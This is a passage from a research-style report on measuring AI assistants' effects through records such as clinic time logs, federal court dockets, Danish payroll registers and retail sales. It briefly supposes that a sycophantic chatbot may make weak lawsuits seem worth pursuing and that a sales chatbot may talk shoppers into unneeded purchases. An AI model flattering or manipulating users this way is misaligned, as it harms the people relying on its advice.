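The Nabla saving was small partly because doctors used the scribe in only 29.5% of visits. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and 18 seconds in the control group. If the 23-second difference came entirely from visits with the scribe, Nabla saved about 78 seconds on each of those notes.

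DAX users felt better without clearly saving time, which is harder to explain. The doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so hope or gratitude may have influenced their answers, as in other unblinded trials. They may also have found correcting a draft less tiring than remembering a whole conversation, which would be a real benefit that a time log does not measure. Records of resignations or sick leave could help distinguish these explanations, but such events are too rare for a two-month trial.

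A larger study without random assignment also found modest savings. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions, including 1,809 who adopted a scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall, so some of the time saved on notes apparently went to other work in the system. Time spent in the system outside working hours did not change significantly.

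Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure burnout. In Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, the study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, says that savings this small are unlikely to account fully for the lower burnout in earlier studies.

Logs and doctors' own reports can also match on average but differ for individual doctors. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) examines doctors at UCSF who chose to use a scribe. Their logged time on notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, and 86.5% of the 252 who answered a survey said the scribe reduced their documentation time. But there was no detectable link between how much time individual doctors reported saving and how much they had saved according to the logs. The estimated chance of reporting a significant reduction was 31% for a doctor whose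 logged time had not changed and 43% for one who had saved 20 minutes per hour, with wide margins of error. A hospital that wants to know which doctors have time for more patients should therefore use the logs. It should still ask the doctors how they are coping, because an extra appointment could cancel out the relief.

Time logs count only activity inside the record system, but some versions of Abridge let doctors review notes in a separate application. If the log does not cover that application, the time doctors spend there will look like time saved.

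### Police reports and company accounts

The same distinction applies outside medicine. If software drafts a police report from body-camera audio, the report is no longer independent evidence of what the officer remembers. The recording and the time of the emergency call are better evidence of the incident because the software did not produce them. If AI bookkeeping software moves a payment from equipment to running costs, a company's reported profit can fall without any change in its business, but its bank balance stays the same.

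### Rules for using AI-assisted records

Researchers can still use such records if they find out which parts the AI could have changed. Three rules help:

1. Record who drafted each field, whether a person, an AI or a person editing an AI draft, and when each doctor gained access to the software. Castro and colleagues could identify AI-drafted notes because doctors had written down that the patient consented to the scribe. That identifies the note, but not which sentences the doctor changed.
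2. Prefer fields that the AI does not write, such as laboratory results, transfusions, dispensed medicines and deaths. An AI that suggests tests or treatments may still influence which of these entries exist.
3. Compare coded conditions with treatments and test results, even if the codes are not the outcome of the study. Researchers often use diagnoses to adjust for how ill patients were. If a scribe adds diagnoses to the records of the same patients, more of them will be expected to die, and an unchanged number of deaths will look like better care.

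## What do court records show about people who use AI without a lawyer?

Court records are a promising way to study people who use an AI assistant because they have no lawyer. Court files now contain plenty of text that AI helped write, but the most important entry, the decision, still comes from a judge who has no reason to please the person who used the AI.

A *docket* is a court's dated list of what happens in a case. A civil case begins when one side, the plaintiff, files a complaint saying what the other side, the defendant, did wrong. The defendant can answer the complaint or ask the judge to dismiss it. Both sides can file motions, which are requests for a ruling. When the case ends, the court records a disposition, such as a dismissal, a settlement or a judgment for one side.

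An assistant can convince its user that a claim is strong, but in a contested case the defendant looks for mistakes in the claim and the judge tests it against the law and the facts. The assistant therefore cannot easily change the ruling just by persuading the user. The papers it drafts can affect the ruling, but if they win the case, the user has usually benefited.

An AI assistant can more easily influence other entries, such as whether the user sues, how many motions they file and whether they accept a settlement, because the user makes these decisions and may follow its advice. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant does not respond, so nobody contests the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 debt collection cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted default judgments. The court should not have granted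 the judgment in 4% of the cases and should have awarded less in 10%.

### What a docket leaves out

When parties settle, the docket usually shows the settlement but not its terms, so a $20,000 settlement looks the same as a $200 one. A judgment may state an amount, but the docket often does not show whether the loser paid it. Court records also omit disputes that never reach court, such as when an assistant helps a tenant recover a deposit with a well-written letter or talks somebody out of filing a hopeless lawsuit.

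State courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, but their records can be harder to use than federal ones. *Low-Income Litigants in the Sandbox* (2023) describes restrictions on access to state court data and missing data on how California debt collection cases ended. The largest studies of AI and self-representation therefore use federal records.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoner petitions. The share of cases with a self-represented ("pro se") plaintiff rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it. The share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year afterwards.

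In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found a similar rise in self-representation in records of more than 4.5 million cases going back to 2005. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff averaged 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in areas where people already often sued without a lawyer, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Self-representation hardly increased in a group of more specialized areas that includes patents and insurance.

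The new cases also create more work for the courts. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to their cases and counted those from the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries per court than before AI. Entries per case had risen by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from the number of cases:

2.58 ≈ 1.87 × 1.38

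Courts had about 87% more of these cases, with 38% more docket entries per case. A docket entry can be a motion, a reply, an order or a hearing date, so a longer docket does not mean that the plaintiff is making progress. Entries per case also rose 23% when the parties had lawyers, who may be using AI too.

### Finding AI in the complaints

Neither study had data on who used AI, so both inferred it from the style of the complaints. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through a commercial AI detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, so 18% is not the share of self-represented plaintiffs who used AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more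 than a third of this year's civil lawsuits outside debt collection in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties.

Cohen-Sasson screened 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The screening combined three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, words that language models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT also met the threshold, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that earlier rate and estimated that 13.9% of recent complaints written without a standard court form showed signs of AI drafting.

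Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique of Shah and Levy's study, argues that AI detectors are unreliable. They can mistake the writing of non-native speakers for AI, and they often miss paraphrased AI text. The single false alarm among 800 older complaints suggests that false alarms are rare for legal documents in general. It is weaker evidence for documents by self-represented people, because the archive that supplied the complaints contains relatively few of theirs. Missed AI text would make the true share higher than 18%.

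### Did AI cause the increase?

Everybody gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there are no courts without AI to compare with, and Shah and Levy therefore call their study descriptive. Georgetown Law proposes two other causes. One is economic hardship, because household debt and missed payments have grown since 2021, and people who cannot pay their bills cannot afford lawyers either. The other is that the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

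Financial hardship explains the growth in self-representation poorly. People who fall behind on their debts are usually defendants, but the growth came from plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Earlier hard times had a much smaller effect, if any. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the share of self-represented cases in 89 federal districts stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% every year from 2005 to 2022, including during the Great Recession. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, but that is hard to reconcile with this range.

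Politics may explain some of the increase in 2025, but not the earlier increase. In Shah and Levy's data, the share of self-represented cases rose from 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year to 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the change of administration. It then rose to 16.8% in 2025. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that Australia's Federal Court also had an increase. It assigned 861 proceedings involving self-represented litigants to judges in the last fiscal year, up from 477 the year before, although the court's figures do not link the rise to AI.

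AI is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the surge. But it is still unknown which of these plaintiffs would have stayed out of court without it, as Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Without that information, the records cannot show whether AI changed the result of anyone's dispute.

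### How the cases ended

Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Shah and Levy conclude that outcomes have hardly changed. Georgetown Law sees a possible improvement because losses fell by 6 percentage points and settlements rose by 3. But dismissals also rose, and a plaintiff whose case is dismissed normally wins nothing. Losses and dismissals together fell only from 79% to 76%, so any improvement is small.

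The number of settlements matters more than their share, and it rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. If most of these plaintiffs received a worthwhile sum, thousands of people have gained since AI arrived. But few have gained if defendants were paying token amounts to get rid of a nuisance, and the docket doesn't include the settlement terms needed to tell which happened.

Cohen-Sasson instead compared recent complaints with and without signs of AI drafting, again leaving out those on standard forms. Complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the others. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of the cases with signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of those without. The cases with these signs were also more likely to end before the defendant had formally answered the complaint (47.8% compared with 39.0%). These figures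 cover only finished cases, which overrepresent quick dismissals.

The plaintiffs' win rates were 6.4% for flagged complaints and 8.4% for the rest. These rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they count only cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side. The percentages correspond to about 3 wins in 47 flagged cases and 28 in 333 others. One more win would have raised the flagged complaints' win rate to about that of the rest, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about AI's effect on winning.

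The difference in dismissals is statistically significant, but it does not show that AI made the complaints worse. The screening detects conspicuous AI text, so someone who used a chatbot for research, or carefully rewrote its draft, would probably end up in the comparison group. The flagged plaintiffs were also more often appearing for the first time in Cohen-Sasson's sample (79.4% against 70.2%), and beginners might do worse with or without AI.

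Cohen-Sasson suggests three explanations for the dismissals. Judges look for a plausible account of the facts, and chatbots may be less reliable at providing one than at providing citations. People may also bring weaker cases to court because drafting is easier. Finally, a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a poor claim seem worth pursuing, which fits the sycophancy experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The court data cannot be used to separate these explanations. But if lawyers rated the underlying facts of each dispute without seeing the complaint, their ratings could at least show whether the flagged plaintiffs had weaker cases to begin with.

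### When the win rate falls but more people win

If an assistant makes it easier to sue, it changes who sues, so the win rate can fall after its release even if it makes nobody less likely to win. Suppose 200 people have disputes. Half would sue with or without an assistant, and the other half, who have weaker cases, would sue only with its help.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
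| 100 people who sue either way | 10 win | 12 win |
| 100 people who sue only with the assistant | Nobody sues | 2 win |
| Win rate among people who sued | 10 of 100 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| Win rate among all 200 people | 10 of 200 (5%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

The assistant helped four more people win, but a researcher with only court records would see the win rate fall from 10% to 7%. The correct comparison uses the share of all people with a dispute who won, which rose from 5% to 7%. Calculating that share requires a count of the people who had a dispute but did not sue.

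In this example, 98 people sued because of the assistant and lost. Those without a fee waiver lost at least the $405 federal filing fee, as well as their time. The assistant helped overall only if the four additional wins were worth more than these losses. Cohen-Sasson points out that some people also value being heard by a court even if they lose, which dockets don't measure.

Law360 describes a plaintiff who probably would not have sued without AI. Nan Zhong approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations about suing four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son, but could not find one to take the cases. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints themselves. Zhong calls AI "a game changer" and credits it with several procedural victories, including the partial defeat of a motion to dismiss. Researchers can confirm the victories from the docket, but not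 what would have happened without AI. Comparing Zhong's results with those of people who had lawyers would not show whether AI helped him, because he could not find a lawyer.

### Randomized offers of legal help

Researchers have already solved this problem for human legal help. Greiner and Pattanayak (*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, 2012) worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. The bureau received more requests for help with appeals over unemployment benefits than it could handle. The researchers randomly chose which of 207 claimants would be offered representation, and got the results from the state agency's records.

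Of the claimants with an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of those without one. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −6 to +16 percentage points. The offer clearly delayed decisions, which came an average of 53 days after the first interview with an offer and 37 days without one. That delay could hurt people waiting for benefits, though Greiner and Pattanayak did not measure when people were paid.

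The students could have been good advocates and still produced this result, because many claimants won without an offer. Of those without an offer who appealed a refusal of benefits, 65% won, compared with 47% in such appeals across Massachusetts. The people who phoned the bureau may have been unusually capable or had unusually strong cases. The judges in these appeals also question witnesses themselves, which helps people without a lawyer. An AI assistant could likewise have little effect if it mainly attracts people who would have done well without it.

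Greiner and Pattanayak focused on the effect of being offered representation (the intention-to-treat effect). They refused to compare represented with unrepresented people because those groups differ in too many other ways. About 39% of the claimants who received no offer found help elsewhere, which would have diluted any effect. The chatbot trial in Sichuan had the same problem.

In two trials with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction, the effect of offering full legal representation differed between courts. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) compared such offers with referral to a lawyer for the day in a Housing Court, and found no statistically significant effect on outcomes such as who kept the home. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, by the same researchers, compared offers of full representation with more limited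 help in a District Court, and found large differences. Tenants offered full representation were more likely to keep the right to live in their homes, and paid less in settlements.

J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* suggests two reasons for the contrast. The Housing Court's forceful mediation sessions may have left lawyers little room to change the result, and the District Court lawyers used more confrontational tactics. A successful trial of an AI assistant in one court would therefore not show that it works in others.

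### A trial of AI legal help

No randomized trial of AI legal help appears to have reported case outcomes yet. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes plans to evaluate several tools with the Superior Court of Los Angeles. One uses AI to direct people to suitable legal help, and another helps court staff find errors before the court grants a default judgment. If both tools were introduced at the same time and researchers only compared outcomes before and after, they could not tell which tool had caused a change.

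A trial already under way in the same court could serve as a model. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, are testing redesigned notices, text reminders and online access to documents and filing, but not AI. They assign about 20,000 eviction cases to different versions by the last digit of the case number. Clerks issue these numbers in order, so the digit should be unrelated to the tenant or the strength of the case. The court's data will show whether the tenant filed an answer, whether the case ended in default, and whether the court issued a writ allowing the eviction.

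Offering tenants an AI assistant instead of the redesigned notice would avoid the problem of a changing mix of cases, because landlords start eviction cases and the assistant would have little influence on who appears in the records. There is also plenty of room for improvement. According to Stanford University, more than half of tenants in Los Angeles eviction cases filed no answer in 2023, and only about 14% had a lawyer, compared with nearly 92% of landlords.

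Such a trial would need to be large. Bernal and Caspi calculate that groups of about 4,000 cases can reveal a change of 3.1 percentage points in the share of tenants who file an answer. If only a fifth of the tenants used the assistant, it would have to raise that share by 15.5 points among its users for the trial to detect the effect:

3.1 ÷ 0.2 = 15.5

An assistant can produce an answer in a minute, so a rise in answers may mean only that more tenants submitted a document. Fewer writs would be better evidence, although some tenants may still have agreed to move out in a settlement. Bernal and Caspi hope to use settlement terms, credit scores and phone location data to find out what happened to tenants' money and housing, but they would first have to be able to obtain those data and link them to individual cases.

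A randomized trial of AI assistance for plaintiffs would have to enroll people before they sue. Researchers could offer the assistant at random to people who call a legal aid line about a dispute, then search court records for every caller in the trial. They would also need to contact the people who never filed a case, since some may have settled the dispute with a letter and others may have given up.

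## What do payroll, credit and company records show?

Someone who wins a court case usually gets most of the benefit, but the benefit of using AI at work can easily go to somebody else. An accountant who finishes a report in half the time may earn a raise or go home early, but may also be given another report to write. Researchers who look for the benefit of an AI assistant in financial records therefore also have to ask who received it.

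### Danish workers and their pay

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about chatbots to Denmark's payroll data. With the national statistics office, they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations, including teachers, software developers, accountants and office clerks. About 25,000, at 7,000 workplaces, completed the survey in late 2024. Denmark's tax authorities compile a monthly register of earnings and hours in every job, and the researchers had these data up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. They could match every respondent because they had drawn their sample from the registers by social security number.

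Many workers reported benefits such as saved time and better work. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied a company version and offered training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot for work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. The registers show that both gaps existed before ChatGPT, so a simple comparison of pay cannot confirm these reports. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences to compare how each group's pay had changed since November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect in any single occupation, among daily users, or among people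 who reported saving more than an hour a day.

Workers' own answers about pay agreed with the registers. Of the chatbot users, 97.7% said that chatbots had not changed their earnings.

The result is less surprising than it looks, because the average reported gain was small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put average time savings at 3%. The effect on pay also depends on how much of the gain employers pass on:

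effect on pay = productivity gain × share passed on to the worker

If workers became 3% more productive and employers passed on half of that gain, pay would rise by 1.5%. The data don't rule this out, because they exclude only pay rises above 2%, which is two thirds of the gain. The results are harder to explain for people who reported saving more than an hour a day, since an hour is 12.5% of an eight-hour day.

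Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few people switched to raise the average. Chatbots may have helped people enter new occupations, or people in new jobs may have found chatbots especially useful. People also often switch occupations for better pay, with or without AI, so the 12 points are not an estimate of AI's effect on their earnings.

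### Why did pay not rise?

Workers may overestimate how much time chatbots save. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this is the full explanation, because the same workers recognize that their pay has not changed. This argument is weak, since workers can know what they are paid and still misjudge how much time a chatbot saves them.

The gains could also be real but go to people other than the chatbot users. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, while fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. Their employers may have received more work for the same pay, and could have kept the gain as profit or passed it on to customers through lower prices or better service. AI also creates some of the additional work. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new tasks because of AI, mostly dealing with their students' use of it.

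Workers may have gained in ways the registers do not record. They might accept unchanged pay if AI makes their work easier or more interesting, and a salaried employee who leaves an hour early may still have the same recorded hours.

Finally, wages may adjust slowly, though two findings count against this as the main explanation. Most of these workers negotiate their pay once a year, so two years allowed only about two rounds, but pay could still change in that time. Changes in earnings varied widely even among similar workers, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no larger effect for software developers, who negotiate individually, than for teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements. Employers may still need more than two years to learn which workers AI has made more productive.

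Different records could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Data that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers overestimate the gain | Output records from employers that give workers AI at random | Workers report saving time, but output per hour does not rise |
| Employers keep the gain | Company accounts from 2023 onwards | Profits rise faster at companies that encourage chatbots |
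| Customers receive the gain | Prices, waiting times and repeat complaints | Service becomes cheaper or better while profits stay flat |
| Work becomes easier | Actual working time, sick leave and resignations | People do the same work in less time, or fewer of them leave |
| Wages adjust slowly | The same pay registers for later years | Users' pay pulls ahead after more pay rounds or a change of job |

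Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check profits. They found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not changed their total hours or wage bills. Any gain to those employers probably came from more or better output, not a smaller payroll.

### People who were not hired

A study of AI users' pay can also miss losses to other people, such as graduates who cannot find a first job. Using records from the payroll company ADP, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment of young workers has declined in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks. The researchers caution that the employment gap between young workers who are more and less exposed to AI shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, possibly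 because ADP has records only for its own clients.

The Danish registers allow a more direct test, because the researchers knew which employers encouraged chatbots. The share of early-career workers in employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 0.33 points due to that encouragement. It can therefore account for at most

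0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

That is less than a quarter of the decline. The calculation does not cover employers that stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace workers later.

### Output records in customer support

An employer's own records can show whether people get more done with AI, which payroll data cannot. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the first field studies to use such records, examined technical support for business customers. An AI assistant raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by about 15%. Less experienced workers gained most, and average service quality did not detectably change.

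Customer support was also one of the 11 Danish occupations. The tools and employers were different, but the output records make it unlikely that support workers everywhere imagined their gains. They also show how output can rise without a guarantee of higher pay.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company randomly gave some of its customer service agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The assistant was available only in the opening stage of a chat, and agents could use, edit or ignore its drafts.

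Agents with access to the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher ratings from customers. But their customers were just as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues call the ratings subjective quality and the repeat contacts objective quality.

AI had partly written the conversations that customers rated, but the ratings could still reflect a real benefit, since customers spent less time in the chat, wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. A friendly tone is less likely to affect repeat contacts than ratings, but repeat contacts, like the return visits in Sichuan, can also fall because people give up.

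However, among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the experiment, the assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts. Averages across all agents, including average speed, did not show this harm. Agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent more time away from each chat when they used the AI, so the AI may have disrupted a routine that already worked well.

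None of these measures shows whether the agents were better off. Faster chats may have made their work less tiring or just brought the next customer sooner. Two of the six researchers work for Alibaba, whose managers have an interest in speed. Researchers would also need records of the agents' pay, hours and resignations to find out what the agents gained.

### Sales in online retail

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports seven randomized experiments that measured the effect of AI in money. A large cross-border online retail platform ran the experiments between September 2023 and June 2024, and some included millions of consumers or products.

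A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything had the largest effect, raising sales by 16.3%. Shoppers in the comparison group had no live help, so this result doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a human assistant. AI that interpreted search queries or wrote product descriptions raised sales by about 2% to 3%, while the researchers detected no effect in advertising. Across the four uses that increased sales, they estimated a gain of about $5 per consumer a year.

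That $5 is additional spending by consumers, not a measure of how much better off they were. A chatbot can increase sales by helping shoppers find the right product or by persuading them to buy something they do not need, and Fang and colleagues could not separate the two. They found that more people bought something, while the average size of a purchase hardly changed and product returns and customer ratings did not get worse. This is some evidence against misleading sales talk. But shoppers may not bother to return a cheap item from abroad, and some may have bought from this platform what they would otherwise have bought elsewhere.

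Another of the experiments tested AI that helped sellers contest chargebacks, in which a bank takes back a card payment from the seller because the buyer has disputed it. The AI raised sellers' success rate by 15%, but the seller's gain was the buyer's loss. Society gains if the AI helped defeat false claims but not if it helped defeat genuine complaints, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

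| Recorded change | Who clearly gains | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter support chats | The employer | Whether agents get easier work or just more of it |
| Fewer repeat contacts | The employer | Whether customers solved their problems or gave up |
| Higher sales | The platform and its sellers | Whether buyers got something worth the price |
| More successful chargeback defences | The sellers | Whether the buyers' complaints were genuine |

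The retail platform was testing its own AI, so it had an interest in the results. The same team there had developed and deployed all seven tools, so the company's sales figures do not meet the definition of a third-party record. Managers chose the uses they thought most promising, so the results may be better than those of a typical AI project. Two of the five researchers consulted for the company during the project, and a third was its employee.

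The sales figures are still valuable because access to the AI was random and each recorded sale was an actual payment. But a company usually decides which experiments to publish and which outcomes to examine. Independent researchers with access to banks' chargeback records or complaints to consumer authorities could check whether buyers gained too.

### Sources of financial data

Outside the workplace, people ask assistants about debts, savings, taxes and their own businesses. At least five kinds of data could show whether the advice helped, and they differ in how independent they are and how much they cover.

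| Source | Who supplies the figures? | What is often missing or wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts | The company, subject to an outside auditor's checks | Most small businesses, and anything that happened since the last report |
| Tax filings | The taxpayer, or an employer that reports wages | Undeclared income and unregistered businesses |
| Bank transactions | The bank | Cash, accounts at other banks and the reason for a payment |
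| Credit files | Lenders, through a credit bureau | Savings, loans from relatives and some short-term loans |
| Owners' own figures | The owner, usually in a survey | Sales and costs that the owner forgot or misjudged |

An assistant that helps prepare a tax return could influence its figures. Auditors reduce that risk for company accounts, but they mostly examine larger firms.

Coverage is often the bigger problem. *Location Matters* (2025), a study of tax compliance in Indonesia, reports that about 2.3 million of an estimated 63 million small businesses are registered, or 3.7%. A study that used tax records to evaluate AI advice would miss almost all the unregistered businesses, and the registered ones are unlikely to be typical.

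Household records have similar gaps. *The Data Gap in AI Financial Guidance Tools* (Coffey, Perera and Diaz, 2026) classifies the data that AI tools need to advise people about money. It rates account balances and credit scores as accessible, income and debts as partly accessible, and cash wages and household composition as not accessible. Evaluators would have the same gaps in their data. If a woman follows an assistant's advice to repay her brother before her credit card, her credit file could look worse even though she has made the choice that matters most to her family.

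### What do we know about people's accounts?

Payroll, credit and company records have so far provided almost no evidence on whether AI assistance helps people. No completed trial of a general-purpose AI assistant appears to have used bank or credit records to test whether people's finances improved. Coffey and colleagues report that companies and nonprofits are introducing AI financial tools faster than anyone can assess their impact.

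The organizations that offer these tools mostly publish other measures. SaverLife, an American nonprofit, reports that its AI money guide raised user retention by nearly 50% after seven weeks in a randomized test, but higher retention doesn't show that people saved more. Kikoff says 8 out of 10 users report that its AI credit coach, Fynn, helps them understand and navigate their credit. Fynn reads users' credit reports, so Kikoff could offer it to a random half of new customers and compare the two groups' credit files a year later.

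HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* describes a study of more than 1.7 million questions about stocks logged on a Chinese AI platform. Users often asked more specific questions over time, and they picked up financial terms from the AI's earlier answers. The researchers say they cannot tell whether anyone became a better investor.

*The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* (Chi, 2026) describes an ongoing trial that will use credit files. It involves about 2,600 students in roughly 70 sections of personal finance courses at two large American public universities. The researchers randomly assign whole sections either to the usual course or to one that adds ten exercises with AI chatbots, on subjects such as budgeting, credit cards and loans. The trial runs until May 2027.

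The main outcomes are tests of financial knowledge and the ability to apply it. For students who consent, the researchers will also obtain credit-bureau data on debts, new credit and late payments. They will collect course grades too, but the AI exercises count towards those grades, so the credit data are more independent.

The trial is smaller than 2,600 students suggests. Students in the same section share a teacher and a timetable, so their results tend to be similar, and each additional student adds less information. The usual adjustment is

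effective sample = students ÷ (1 + (section size − 1) × similarity)

The researchers expect the correlation between the results of students in the same section to lie between 0.02 and 0.10. With 38 students per section, the trial would provide as much statistical information as about 1,500 independent students if the correlation is 0.02, and about 550 if it is 0.10. The credit data will cover fewer people, since some will not consent. Many students also have short credit histories, and those who take the course in the final term will have had little time afterward to make or miss payments.

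*Evaluating the effectiveness of financial coaching* (2025) reports a large randomized trial of a year-long coaching programme at Catholic Charities Dallas. Quarterly credit data showed no significant effect on clients' credit scores or debts in collections. If a year with a human coach does not clearly change these figures, ten chatbot exercises may not either. The coaching could still have helped people to budget or worry less, which credit data may not detect. The same design would suit a trial of an AI assistant.

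### Simulated lifetimes

The effects of financial advice can take decades to appear, so some researchers simulate them. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write a request for advice on spending and investing. They then created simulated people with realistic wages, job losses, taxes and investment returns. For each year of a simulated life, they took a request from a respondent in similar circumstances, inserted the simulated person's current finances and sent it to GPT-5.2. The model then converted its written advice into amounts to spend, save and invest, which the simulated person followed exactly.

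The results were mostly favourable when judged by the standard economic theory of lifetime saving. Nearly everyone over 30 built up sizeable savings, and more than 99% of people invested in shares, mainly through diversified funds. But the advice relied on simple rules of thumb. People cut their spending too sharply after losing a job, even when they had savings, and spent too little in retirement.

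In the simulation, the model recommended fewer shares in response to requests written by women than to those written by men. Choukhmane and colleagues tested why by adding statements such as "I am a man" to random requests, which they could not have done with account records. They found that about a third of the difference came from the model responding differently to the same request when the stated gender changed. The rest came from differences in what men and women had written.

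Whether AI investment advice appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports a study in which most models recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. This extra caution barely reduced long-term volatility and could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, although advisers' fees would cancel out much of their advantage. Choukhmane and colleagues instead compared AI advice with what people currently do and with economic theory. The same cautious portfolio can benefit somebody who keeps all their savings in cash but leave somebody with a good adviser worse off.

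A simulation measures the quality of advice, not how much people benefit from it, because they may ignore the advice, follow half of it or abandon it when the market falls. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people choosing a pension portfolio responded substantially to AI recommendations. The advice mainly changed how much risk they took and did not robustly improve their returns for a given level of risk. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues studied customers of a large European savings bank, a setting closer to everyday banking, but the AI was a specialized investment system rather than a general chatbot.

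The pension experiment also shows why account balances alone could mislead. Suppose an assistant persuades people to move from 40% shares to 70%, with the rest in bonds that return 3%. In a year when shares gain 10%, their return rises from 5.8% to 7.9%, and the assistant looks excellent. The same advice increases their loss from 2.2% to 6.1% in a year when shares lose 10%. Researchers therefore need to adjust for risk or follow the accounts through bad markets as well as good ones.

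### Business advice in Kenya

Trials with small businesses have measured sales and profits, but without using records. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The entrepreneurs reported their own sales and profits for the past 7 and 30 days in three surveys before the trial and four during it. The results, which are sometimes described as effects on revenue and profit, are based on these self-reports.

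Otis and colleagues did not detect an average effect. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

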